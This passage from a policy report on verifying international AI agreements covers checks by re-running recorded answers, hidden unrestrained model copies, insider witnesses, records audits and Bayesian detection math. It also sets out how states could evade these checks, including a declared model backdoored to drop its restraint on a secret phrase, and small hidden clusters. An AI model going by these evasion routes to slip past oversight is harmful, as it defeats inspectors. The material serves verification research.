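A matching hash identifies the file in storage but does not prove that the chips used it to answer a particular question. To check this, inspectors can run the same question through the declared weights on a cluster they trust and compare the new answer with the recorded one.

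A model's output is hard to reproduce exactly, because models normally choose each token partly at random and chips round numbers differently depending on what else they are processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model, with the random choice turned off, answered the same question 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers.

Their solution is to fix the random choices with a shared seed, a number from which both computers generate the same random sequence. More than 98 per cent of tokens then match exactly, and where they differ there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives. From about 300 tokens, Karvonen and colleagues could tell almost perfectly whether an operator had secretly substituted a compressed version of the model. Checking an answer is also typically three to five times as fast as generating it, because the inspectors'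 computer already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, built this into a scheme that records every answer and repeats a random selection on an isolated server. They wanted to stop thieves from smuggling weights out of a company inside ordinary answers. On the largest model they tested, which had 30 billion parameters, they reduced the room for hidden information to less than 0.5 per cent. Large 4 is 35 times that size.

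Inspectors could use both checks at the ministry's site as follows. They test the declared model, find that it refuses to plan unlawful attacks, and note the hash of its weights. On Monday the gateway records a million questions with their answers, and the inspectors draw 300 of these pairs. Their trusted cluster loads the declared weights, confirms the hash, and repeats each question with the recorded seed and instructions. Nearly every token matches in 299 cases. In the other case, an officer had asked for a plan to attack a hospital and received three pages. The declared weights refuse the same request in the first sentence, so something else must have written the plan, and the inspectors have found a violation without needing to find the unrestrained file.

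They were lucky, however. If only ten of the million answers came from the unrestrained copy, 300 random checks would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Software on the trusted cluster could improve the odds by first searching all the records for questions about attacks, though officers might learn to word those questions differently.

| What the state does | Hash of the declared file | Repeated answers |
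|---|---|---|
| Uses only the declared model | Matches | Match |
| Replaces the declared file with an unrestrained copy | Does not match | Differ where the restraint matters, and perhaps elsewhere |
| Keeps the declared file but sends some recorded questions to an unrestrained copy | Matches | Differ if the sample includes one of them |
| Runs an unrestrained copy and keeps its answers out of the record | Matches | Match |
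| Declares a model that drops its restraint when it reads a secret phrase | Matches | Match |
| Runs an unrestrained copy at a site inspectors do not know about | Matches | Match |

In the last three rows, both checks give the same results as they would for an honest state. In the secret phrase case, the declared weights produced the unlawful plan and will produce it again whenever someone repeats the question, so inspectors would discover the violation only if they or their software read the answer as well as checking that it matches.

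The most direct threat at a known site is answers kept out of the record. The power account would help detect them, because a copy that leaves no record still uses chips and electricity. Repeating the declared work makes the account more accurate by showing how much energy that work should have taken. But if 590 chips could go undetected in the account, sixteen easily could too.

Secrecy may be a greater obstacle than any of these. Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway for companies that serve models to outside customers. To use it, a defence ministry would have to store every question its officers asked and run a sample of them through a machine that a rival government had helped to build. Few militaries would agree to this for their war plans, even if the inspectors never saw the text. They might accept it for less sensitive systems, such as those that handle logistics, but these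 need checking less.

### How soon inspectors could use these methods

In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of verification could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. Baker and colleagues (2025) were more guarded and warned about unbuilt and untested technology. They called for purpose-made sensors, server enclosures that would reveal tampering, and small computing clusters that rival states could guard together, among other things.

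The two judgements are compatible, because Harack and colleagues made theirs conditional on an effort that has hardly begun. The experiments of 2026 made real progress on sensors and classifiers, but each covered only one chip, one server or a simulated building. The re-running methods work on models much smaller than the best current ones, and the gateway is still only a design.

A convincing next step would be a trial at a working data centre. One team would run an unrestrained copy of a declared model at times it chose, and another would try to find it using only the evidence inspectors would have. None of the experiments described here tested whether such a copy could be found, though this case matters most for a promise about how a military model behaves.

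## Insiders, documents and intelligence services

Human sources matter most when a violation leaves few physical traces, and an unrestrained copy of a declared model leaves very few. A state may be able to hide sixteen chips from every power meter, but not from the engineer who set them up. That engineer could tell an inspector, as could whoever copied the weights, retrained them or gave the order.

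Biological weapons inspectors face the same problem. A tank that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a laboratory developing defences against plague needs plague bacteria. The Soviet Union ran the world's largest biological weapons programme inside a civilian industry of this kind, and other governments learned its size mainly from two scientists who defected.

### How the Soviet biological programme stayed hidden

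In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of such weapons. The convention had no inspectors, and an attempt to add some failed in 2001, as Rissanen (2002) recounts in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*. When the Soviet Union signed, its leaders had probably already decided to expand their existing programme and use genetic engineering to make germs more useful as weapons. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) dates that decision to between 1969 and 1971.

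In 1973 the government founded Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that did much of the research. It had 30,000 employees, according to Grey Dynamics' *Sons of Biopreparat*, and estimates for the whole programme, including its military side, reach 65,000. The Federation of American Scientists puts the number of experts on deadly pathogens at 1,000 to 2,000.

Outsiders had some hints of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a weapons factory at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people, and by the mid-1980s American and British intelligence agencies had collected extensive information on the programme. Their political leaders acted only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late 1989. He revealed a programme ten times larger than either country had estimated. By then Biopreparat had existed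 for sixteen years, fourteen of them with the Biological Weapons Convention in force.

Secrecy inside the programme helps to explain the delay. Zilinskas reports that the Soviet Union classified the programme more highly than its nuclear weapons because the programme, unlike those weapons, was illegal. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about top-level decisions, and its scientists learned much of what they knew about military plans from military colleagues who talked in relaxed moments. Pasechnik could describe his own institute in detail but could not explain how the generals meant to use its products. Ken Alibek, who defected in 1992, had been a deputy director of Biopreparat and could describe more of the organisation. He later published a memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), with Stephen Handelman.

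### What the site visits settled

In January 1991, American and British experts visited four institutes that Pasechnik knew well. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who went on all the visits, describes them in the same 2002 yearbook as Rissanen's article. Long negotiations had given the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said milling machines in sealed enclosures were for grinding salt. At Obolensk, they cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. Alibek, who took part in the visits on the Soviet side, later confirmed that the hosts had lied.

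In September 1992, Russia agreed to allow visits to its non-military biological sites at any time. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the three governments would also consider visits to military sites, with sampling and staff interviews. Teams visited four sites in 1993 and 1994, including Obolensk for a second time, but narrow legal definitions of a "site" kept them from fully exploring neighbouring buildings, and Russia never opened the military laboratories.

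The visitors found large production lines in hardened buildings, chambers for testing germs in the air and space for filling weapons. They found no weapon, but what they saw matched Pasechnik's account and confirmed that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. They could not establish whether Russia had stopped. Western experts were widely split, according to Kelly. Some believed the programme was still running, and others believed Russia could no longer revive it. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the old programme in 1992, but later officials called it purely defensive. Russia says it has no biological weapons and does no illegal work on them, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

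Russia demanded return visits in the United States, and the drug company Pfizer objected so strongly that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene. Kelly believes the industry's anger contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject an inspection system for the convention. AI developers protect their weights and code at least as closely as drug companies protect their secrets, so American negotiators could meet similar resistance.

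Pasechnik helped the teams mainly by telling them where to go and which explanations to doubt. Without his information, a visitor might well have believed the story about the salt.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and espionage

Baker and colleagues propose six verification layers for AI, three of which depend largely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

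A whistleblower needs a safe way to reach inspectors. Encrypted messages offer little protection if the employer has cameras in the office and controls the computer. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors run a secure building near the developer's offices, and that the state be required to send relevant employees there regularly. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody could identify a whistleblower by the length of their visit. Employees could read the parts of the state's declaration that concern their own work, on a screen that neither side's officials can see. An engineer who knows nothing about a violation might still notice that the declaration gives the wrong date for a training run.

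Interviews can produce evidence from people who do not intend to give any, as happened at Koltsovo. Inspectors ask several employees the same questions and compare the answers. The two sides would agree on the questions beforehand to protect trade secrets, but this also lets the state coach its staff. Better lie detectors would help, though Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

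Both methods depend on a list of employees, which is another declaration. Inspectors can check whether the people on the list know what their jobs require, and can check published research for authors missing from the list. Baker and colleagues add that any impostors the state sends could report the deception. But the staff of an undeclared building might not appear on any list.

Intelligence services don't need a list or the state's permission. They can recruit an official, intercept a message or break into a network. Baker and colleagues would leave this work to national agencies, which have decades of experience, and note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. However, other countries cannot easily check what an agency tells them, and the agency may not tell them much. Pasechnik's name did not appear in a newspaper until 1994, according to Zilinskas. A government that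 learns of a hidden AI system might likewise keep it from inspectors to protect its source or a trade deal.

### False and planted reports

If inspectors speak to 10,000 employees a year and one in a thousand makes a mistaken or invented claim, they will receive ten false reports annually from a state that is hiding nothing. Rewards could increase that number. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information, and three people who reported Merrill Lynch shared $83 million, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

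Baker and colleagues would reward only reports that someone can confirm independently. This discourages false reports, but it can leave an honest witness unrewarded when the crime is well hidden. An engineer who truthfully reports an encrypted drive in a colonel's safe would get nothing if the colonel moved it before inspectors arrived.

Governments can also plant reports. A rival could send a false witness to get inspectors into a sensitive laboratory. The inspected state could supply a story it can easily disprove, so that inspectors doubt the next report. The best protection is to ask every source for details that inspectors can check elsewhere. American and British analysts compared what the Soviet defectors told them with satellite images and other intelligence before relying on it.

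If a report remains ambiguous, inspectors can start by asking the state for an explanation. Baker and colleagues suggest then investigating the particular site or team more closely, and seeking greater access if that fails. In an extreme case, inspectors could ask the state to switch off some of its computing clusters while they investigate. The shutdown would be expensive, which is one reason a rival might plant a report.

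### The chance that somebody talks

Suppose *n* people know about a violation and each has a probability *q* of reporting it. If they decide independently, the formula for random chip inspections applies here too:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

When *q* is 1 per cent, the chance is 63 per cent with 100 people and 10 per cent with ten.

The Soviet case suggests that a *q* of 1 per cent can be far too high. At that rate, 30,000 employees would have produced about 300 reports. The Federation of American Scientists names Pasechnik as the first defector from Biopreparat, after sixteen years. Many employees presumably did not know what the work was for. But even if only the 1,000 to 2,000 pathogen experts knew, one report in that time implies a *q* of 0.05 to 0.1 per cent. This is one case, in a country that was very hard to leave, so it gives only a rough idea of how low *q* can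 go.

The formula also assumes that insiders decide independently whether to talk, which is doubtful. A state can select everyone on a secret project for loyalty, threaten them all with prison, and give them the same reasons to stay silent. Former Soviet scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author that they had all attended KGB briefings, where they were told that the United States was still developing biological weapons and the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists found this crude, but anyone who believed it had less reason to feel guilty.

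Suppose that half of all secret projects have staff so loyal that nobody will ever talk, while in the other half each person has a 2 per cent chance of talking. The average chance is still 1 per cent.

| People who know | Independent, q = 1% | Independent, q = 0.1% | Shared loyalty, average q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 43% |
| 287 | 94% | 25% | 50% |
| 1,254 | Over 99.9% | 71% | 50% |

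In the last column, the chance never exceeds 50 per cent, however many people know. Inspectors who relied on the first column would be far too confident about a large project.

Shared circumstances can also lead several insiders to talk at around the same time. Other defectors followed Pasechnik, and scientists who stayed in Russia began to discuss their work, but by then the Soviet Union was collapsing or had dissolved. Inspectors of a closed state might hear nothing from insiders for fifteen years and then a great deal in a single year. Hussein Kamel's flight from Iraq had a similar effect because it prompted the government itself to hand over documents.

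### How many people a hidden model needs

The last two rows of the table are based on real teams. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. Meta's Llama 3 had 529. The companies define contributors differently, and the lists probably leave out people who build and maintain data centres. A secret project to train a frontier model would need many of the same skills, though its managers could tell some staff that the work was lawful.

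Removing a restraint from an existing model takes far fewer people. Five would be enough: one engineer with access to the weights, two more to retrain and test the copy, an officer to give the order and someone to keep the key. With a *q* of 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of them reports it is about 5 per cent. Wasil and colleagues list keeping the organisation small as a way to defeat whistleblower programmes, and a project that only modifies a stored model can easily stay small.

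More people learn of the copy when it is used. If fifty staff officers put questions to it, 55 people know about it and the chance of a leak rises to about 42 per cent. The officers would also know that the model had agreed to plan an unlawful attack, which no power meter can detect. Inspectors should therefore want to interview the officers who use a military model as well as the engineers who built it. A state that keeps the copy in reserve for a war can avoid this exposure until the war begins.

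Automation could shrink these groups further. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development by the company's own measure, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that the AI completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but considers the real gain in productivity unclear.

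These figures measure work rather than staff, but they allow a rough test. If the 26 per cent of work needed no people, a project of 287 would shrink to 212, and at a *q* of 1 per cent the chance of a report would fall only from 94 to 88 per cent. If the project needed an eighth as many people, it would have 36 and the chance would be 30 per cent. Today's figures don't support a reduction that large. Anthropic says that Claude is not fully autonomous in any area it measured, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review of the code as the new bottleneck. But a state could review code less carefully if it were in a hurry, or wait for better agents.

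Automation would matter more for secret training, where inspectors could otherwise expect hundreds of witnesses, than for the stored copy, which involves only five people. Secret training would still need builders, electricians and guards, but they may not know what the computers are doing.

AI agents leave records, and inspectors could learn a lot from them if a state kept them honestly. According to Mint, Anthropic screens every action its agents take and sends about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of training AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. People would then have to remove that behaviour before they could cheat, and those people would be potential witnesses. There may be few of them, since the builders of an unrestrained model already know how to remove trained behaviour.

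Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees. Such evaluators could become useful witnesses to what happens inside a declared company because their careers would not depend on the company, but they would have no reason to be in an undeclared building.

### Who would protect a witness

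The states best able to keep a large secret are often those where witnesses are in most danger. A government that controls the courts, the press and the telephone network can punish a whistleblower's family as well as the whistleblower. Baker and colleagues suggest offering asylum, but an engineer with elderly parents may not be able to accept it. They admit that strict compartmentalization and a loyal staff might defeat the whole scheme.

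Laws in more open countries do not yet fill the gap for military AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the largest models to punish employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks if they report serious dangers to the authorities. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Since August 2026 the European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act, but the act does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes.

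Neither law would protect an engineer who told a foreign inspector about a classified model. In the United States that would normally be a crime, and China's laws on espionage and state secrets are even broader. An agreement would therefore have to require each state to make such reports legal and to let inspectors check that employees know this. A government that signed could still arrest someone on another pretext, but arresting a person who had just visited the inspectors' building would itself be a warning sign.

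### Purchases, payrolls and money

Records can support a witness's account and sometimes substitute for it. Inspectors learned from Iraq's payrolls and organisation charts how many people worked on its nuclear bomb. A hidden AI project would also pay salaries, buy equipment and sign contracts, and Baker and colleagues propose auditing whether an organisation's spending makes sense. For example, a company that claimed to spend $1 billion on computing for weather forecasts should be able to justify that amount.

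How well this works depends on the size of the project. At about $31,000 per H100, the price implied by the earlier figure of $500,000 for sixteen, the chips would cost:

| Hidden system | H100s | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of Mistral's Large 4 | 16 | $0.5 million |
| 5,000 simultaneous tasks | 1,600 | $50 million |
| A very large cluster | 100,000 | $3.1 billion |

An auditor should notice a missing $3 billion. A defence ministry could hide $50 million inside a larger programme, and would have little need to conceal $500,000.

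Wasil and colleagues recommend that banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware and compare them with customs data. They point out that buyers can use shell companies, or avoid imports by using older or domestic chips. These checks work best when the cheating state does not control the bank. If chip totals show that equipment is missing, payment records might identify the buyer.

Hiring records would help inspectors find undeclared projects that need rare skills. Inspectors could look for specialists who leave a declared laboratory together, stop publishing and keep drawing a government salary. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because its leading physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. These signs are weaker evidence in AI, where companies already keep much of their research secret and people change jobs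 often. They would not reveal a project run by five people who stayed in their existing jobs.

The most revealing documents would be the order to make the copy, the plan for using it and the list of people who hold the key. Inspectors are unlikely to find these without help. The Soviet programme must have produced a huge amount of paperwork, but Zilinskas writes that every official document about it from the time is still classified. Outsiders learned most of what they know about it from people who worked there.

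## How much confidence a clean search can give

If inspectors check the chip records, satellite images and sensor data, interview the engineers, and find no sign of an undeclared system, they may still have missed one. How confident they should be that none exists depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed, and on how strongly they suspected one before they started.

### How belief changes when nothing turns up

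Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If *P* is the chance of a hidden programme before the search, and *m* is the chance that the search would miss one, then:

chance after a clean search = (P × m) ÷ (P × m + 1 − P)

Suppose a state has a 20 per cent chance of having a hidden programme, and inspectors have a 50 per cent chance each year of finding one if it exists. Over three years they would miss it 12.5 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 such states, 200 would have a programme, and inspectors would miss 25 of those. The 800 states without a programme would also have clean records, so 25 of the 825 states with clean records, or about 3 per cent, would be hiding one.

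If the search had only a 5 per cent chance of finding a programme each year, inspectors would miss 171 of the 200 over three years, and three clean years would lower the chance of an undeclared programme only to about 18 per cent. Inspectors would need about 40 clean years to lower it to 3 per cent.

The last column of the table uses the 50 per cent search again, but adds a 40 per cent chance that none of the inspectors' methods can detect the site.

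| Clean years | Search finds 50% a year | Search finds 5% a year | 50% search, 40% chance the site is invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 19% | 15% |
| 3 | 3% | 18% | 11% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 13% | 9% |

The chance that an undeclared programme exists never falls below about 9 per cent, however often inspectors repeat the search and find nothing, because 80 of the 200 programmes are in places they can't see.

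The result depends heavily on the starting figure, which the formula does not supply. A government that began 90 per cent sure of a hidden programme would still put the chance at 53 per cent after three clean years of the 50 per cent search. Governments that were nearly certain about Iraq's weapons in 2002 could therefore remain fairly sure after months of inspections found no stockpile, and they were wrong mainly because they had started out too sure.

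Clean results also go out of date, because a state can start a programme after the inspectors have looked. If the search is weak, inspectors can become less confident each year even though they never find anything. Suppose a state without a programme has a 2 per cent chance of starting one each year. With the 50 per cent search, the chance of a hidden programme eventually settles at about 2 per cent. With the 5 per cent search, it rises from 20 to nearly 21 per cent after the first clean year and keeps climbing towards 39 per cent.

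### Methods that miss the same things

Suppose inspectors have three methods, each of which finds 60 per cent of hidden sites. If the methods fail independently, all three miss a site only 6.4 per cent of the time (0.4³), and a clean search using all three lowers the estimated probability of a hidden site from 20 per cent to under 2 per cent. If instead all three find every large site and no small ones, together they still find only 60 per cent, and the probability falls only to 9 per cent.

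Satellite photographs, thermal images and electricity records come close to this second case. They all depend on the size of the site, so they all miss a sixteen-chip machine in an office. A fourth method of the same kind would add almost nothing. A much weaker method, such as a whistleblower programme, that found one in five small sites would lower the 9 per cent to about 7.

Most of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues call largely independent would fail together if a loyal team of five ran an unrestrained model on chips that nobody had counted. Power sensors and network taps can monitor only the chips they are attached to, and interviews and whistleblower programmes work less well against a team that small and loyal. The layers do work in different ways, so other failures can be independent. For example, a flaw in a chip's security features would not make an engineer lie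 in an interview.

Inspectors have too few past cases to learn how often their methods fail together. They could find out by extending the data-centre trial suggested earlier to hidden systems of several sizes and recording which methods miss which systems.

### Checking a sample of records

Inspectors rarely have time to read every log or open every server. The formula given earlier for random chip inspections works well for long lists. For a short list of *N* records, of which *k* are false, the exact chance of finding at least one false record by checking *n* of them is:

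chance = 1 − C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose a site has ten logs, two of them false, and inspectors check three. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three logs from ten and C(8, 3) = 56 ways to choose three from the eight true ones, so the chance of finding at least one false log is 1 − 56/120, or 53 per cent. This assumes that inspectors always recognise a false log when they read it. If they recognise only half of the false logs they read, the chance falls to 28 per cent.

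When only one record is false, the formula reduces to *n* ÷ *N*. Inspectors who want a 95 per cent chance of finding it must check 95 per cent of the list.

The formula covers only records on the list, so it gives inspectors no help in finding the forty-first system.

### The route that inspectors watch least

Different methods can reinforce one another when they cover the same route to a violation, but strong coverage of one route can't make up for weak coverage of another. In the framework by Baker and colleagues, inspectors can conclude that a state is complying only if they complete every subgoal, so a state that wants to cheat needs only one subgoal to fail.

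Suppose inspectors have a 60 per cent chance each year of detecting secret training on thousands of chips, a 20 per cent chance of detecting an unrestrained copy inside a declared data centre, and a 2 per cent chance of detecting such a copy on sixteen chips in an office. The average is 27 per cent, but a state that wants only the unrestrained copy will use the office and face a 2 per cent risk. If inspectors spend their budget on raising the chance of detecting secret training from 60 per cent to 90, that state's risk does not change.

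A state does not always have every route open to it. A state that needs a new and stronger model can't train it on sixteen chips, so the 2 per cent is irrelevant in its case. Inspectors should compare the routes that lead to a particular violation and spend their next hour on the least watched one.

### When the risk of detection deters

A search can also work by discouraging states from cheating. Suppose a state gains *G* if it cheats undetected and loses *L* if inspectors catch it, compared with keeping its promise. If *p* is the chance of detection, the state's average return from cheating is:

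(1 − p) × G − p × L

Cheating stops paying when this is below zero, which happens when:

p > G ÷ (G + L)

If a state would lose four times as much from being caught as it would gain from cheating undetected, a detection chance above 20 per cent is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, inspectors need a chance above 90 per cent. A modest search may therefore deter a state from a violation of modest value but not from one that might win a war.

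Here *p* is the chance of detection over the whole life of the violation. A search with a 5 per cent chance of finding a programme each year has a 40 per cent chance of finding one that lasts ten years, which makes long projects easier to deter than short ones. *p* is also the cheating state's own estimate of that chance. An intelligence agency that can find very small sites but keeps this ability secret may therefore catch more cheats but will deter fewer than one that reveals it.

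The formula also assumes that detection leads to punishment. If other governments act on only a quarter of the violations that inspectors detect, and a state keeps its gain whenever they do nothing, the required probability of detection rises from 20 per cent to 80 per cent. If they act on fewer than a fifth, even certain detection would not deter a violation. When North Korea refused inspectors access to two sites in 1993, the Security Council responded by inviting it to comply.

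### What false alarms cost

The examples so far have assumed that inspectors never find signs of a programme that doesn't exist. Suppose instead that their methods produce an alarm in 50 per cent of years when a state has a programme and 10 per cent of years when it has none. If inspectors initially put the chance of a programme at 20 per cent, an alarm raises it to 56 per cent, so nearly half of such alarms would be false. If they initially put it at 2 per cent, the same alarm raises it only to 9 per cent.

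Inspectors can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but they will then miss more real programmes. They could also use a sensitive method first and check its alarms with a second method that fails for different reasons. For example, an unusual electricity bill might justify a visit but not an accusation.

Frequent false alarms weaken deterrence as well, because a state that expects punishment even when it complies has less to lose by cheating. If other governments wrongly punish honest states with probability *f*, the requirement becomes:

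p > (G + f × L) ÷ (G + L)

If the loss is four times the gain and *f* is 10 per cent, the chance of detection needed rises from 20 to 28 per cent.

### How the IAEA reaches a broader conclusion

The IAEA collects evidence on each state, looks for contradictions and reaches a verdict in words, without publishing a probability. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, took nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). That averages about five samples and fifteen images per state, but the agency tailors its approach to individual states (IAEA, 2014), so the same verdict can rest on very different amounts of searching.

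For a state with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, the agency usually either draws the broader conclusion or, if it is still evaluating whether anything is undeclared, says only that *declared* material remained in peaceful activities.

In the latest count, for 2025, 75 states had the broader conclusion and 63 were still under evaluation, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The number of states with the conclusion has changed little. It was 70 in the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2018* and 69 in its *Safeguards Statement for 2019*. At the end of 2022 it was 74, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). It was 75 in 2024, after Morocco received the conclusion for the first time.

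"Still under evaluation" is a useful category because it lets the agency report on a state without accusing or clearing it. The agency also distinguishes between finding something suspicious and being unable to look. It did not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine in 2025 because the war prevented it from verifying some declared material, but the European Union notes that the agency found no indications of proliferation concern there. For several of Iran's facilities, the agency could draw no conclusion even about material Iran had previously declared.

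These verdicts are easiest to justify for states that are unlikely to have a hidden programme, where they matter least. If a state has little reason to want a bomb and the chance of a hidden programme starts at 1 per cent, even a poor search that finds nothing will leave it at or below 1 per cent. The agency's record also gives no evidence of how well it could clear a major military power. China and the United States are among the five nuclear-weapon states that accept safeguards voluntarily, and for these the IAEA (2024) draws conclusions only about declared material in selected facilities.

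Once the agency has drawn the broader conclusion for a state, it can combine its measures more efficiently and relax some routine checks. This saves money, but if the conclusion was wrong, the lighter inspections are less likely to reveal the mistake.

### What a finding about AI could say

Baker and colleagues expect that inspectors would never complete any of the subgoals perfectly, so their conclusion would be a probability, such as a 90 per cent chance that a state is complying. An AI inspectorate could publish such figures, but a single figure for the whole state would hide the large differences between a secret data centre and a machine in an office.

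A separate figure for each scale of hidden computing would be better. Each row of the table starts from a 20 per cent suspicion. The detection rates are invented, but they are lower for smaller systems, as the evidence suggests they should be.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Assumed chance of detection each year | Chance that the site exists after three clean years |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70% | Under 1% |
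| 10,000 | 30% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 18% |
| 16 | 0.5% | 20% |

With these figures, the inspectorate could reasonably publish something like this:

"We found no indication that the state operated an undeclared site of 100,000 or more H100-equivalents during the past three years. If such a site had existed, we estimate that we would have had at least a 70 per cent chance of finding it in any one year. We draw no conclusion about sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents or fewer, about stored weights, or about which models ran on declared chips."

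The statement includes the detection rate, which the IAEA's wording does not, so a government that starts with a different level of suspicion can calculate its own confidence. It would also give a cheating state a fairly good idea of how small its site should be to avoid detection. Inspectors could publish a rounded figure and give governments the details in confidence, but a cheating government would also be entitled to those details.

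### MIRI's case that covert projects would struggle

Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty that would halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities. Critics often object that a government would sign it and continue in secret. MIRI replies that such a project would need chips and new research, that inspectors could restrict both, and that the threat of punishment would deter most attempts.

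The reply predicts that inspectors would find the vast majority of existing chips and effectively all new ones. It gives a guess of between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents escaping monitoring, but stresses that nobody knows the real number. That number should fall over time as hidden chips break and inspectors keep looking.

Research is harder to monitor. MIRI cites early evidence that developers made about two-thirds of recent AI innovations with less computing power than sixteen H100s provide, so chip controls would not prevent such work. But few people may be capable of it. One guess is that if the top 500 researchers stopped, AI methods would improve at about a third of the present rate. Inspectors could track what those people do and place auditors inside the companies that employ them, much as the American nuclear regulator keeps two inspectors at every power plant. MIRI admits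 it does not yet have a workable definition of the research it wants to restrict.

The argument is fairly strong for a project that has to continue for years. If inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding the project each year, they have an 83 per cent chance of finding it within five years, and its chips wear out in the meantime. But the argument depends on people doing the research. MIRI says verification would be harder if AI systems took over that work, and by Anthropic's own measure, they have already taken over part of it at Anthropic.

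The argument is much less reassuring about an unrestrained copy of a finished model, because such a copy needs no new research. Even 10,000 hidden chips, the low guess, would be enough for 625 machines with sixteen chips each, and a state could leave them switched off until a war.

MIRI also relies on enforcement, expecting leaders who believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone to threaten other states with sanctions and, if necessary, the destruction of their AI infrastructure. This makes *L* enormous in the deterrence formula, so even a small chance of detection should be enough to deter cheating. But a leader with that belief would gain nothing from cheating and would hardly need deterring. A leader tempted to cheat probably thinks superintelligence is controllable and would bring victory, which makes *G* enormous too. That leader might also doubt that anyone would bomb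 the data centres of a nuclear-armed country.

MIRI thinks the main obstacle is a lack of political will rather than physical impossibility. This may well be right for large training projects, but a sixteen-chip machine would be hard to see from a satellite even with strong political will.

### Three inspections or seven

How much doubt governments should accept is partly a political choice, according to an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks. Its main example is the 1963 attempt to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two governments also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground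 tests.

Each number reflected a government's judgement of how much uncertainty it could accept, and no technical expert had calculated either. A calculation would still have helped to show how much each extra inspection raised the chance of detection. Suppose seismographs recorded 50 ambiguous events a year and inspectors chose among them at random. If one was a secret test, three inspections would have had a 6 per cent chance of finding it and seven would have had a 14 per cent chance. If five were secret tests, the chances of finding at least one would have been 28 and 55 per cent. If a state stood to lose twice as much from detection as it would gain from cheating, a risk of detection above 33 per cent would have deterred it. Seven inspections would therefore have deterred a series of five tests, but three would not. Governments would still have had to judge what the other side would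 gain by cheating and how they would respond if they detected it.

The extra inspections also gave each side more opportunities to spy. The War on the Rocks article argues that this problem will be worse for AI, because one cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes. Inspectors who check chip counts, network traffic and usage could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Someone who combined even a narrow record of compliance with satellite images and data on power use and hiring might work out the timing of a laboratory's experiments.

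Better AI tools help inspectors find violations, but they also help them extract secrets from data collected for another purpose, perhaps years earlier. If a state responds by releasing less, more doubt remains, and opponents of the agreement at home can use that doubt to demand further access. The proposed remedy, which the author calls "filterability", is a monitoring system that would separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check exactly what inspectors had collected and kept. The author acknowledges that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined government.

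The trade-off between assurance and exposure varies by check. Counting chips in a warehouse exposes much less than reading a general's questions to a military model. Negotiators could start with the checks that give the most assurance for the least exposure, although the evidence most likely to reveal an undeclared parallel system is often the most secret.

### What inspectors can do with ambiguous evidence

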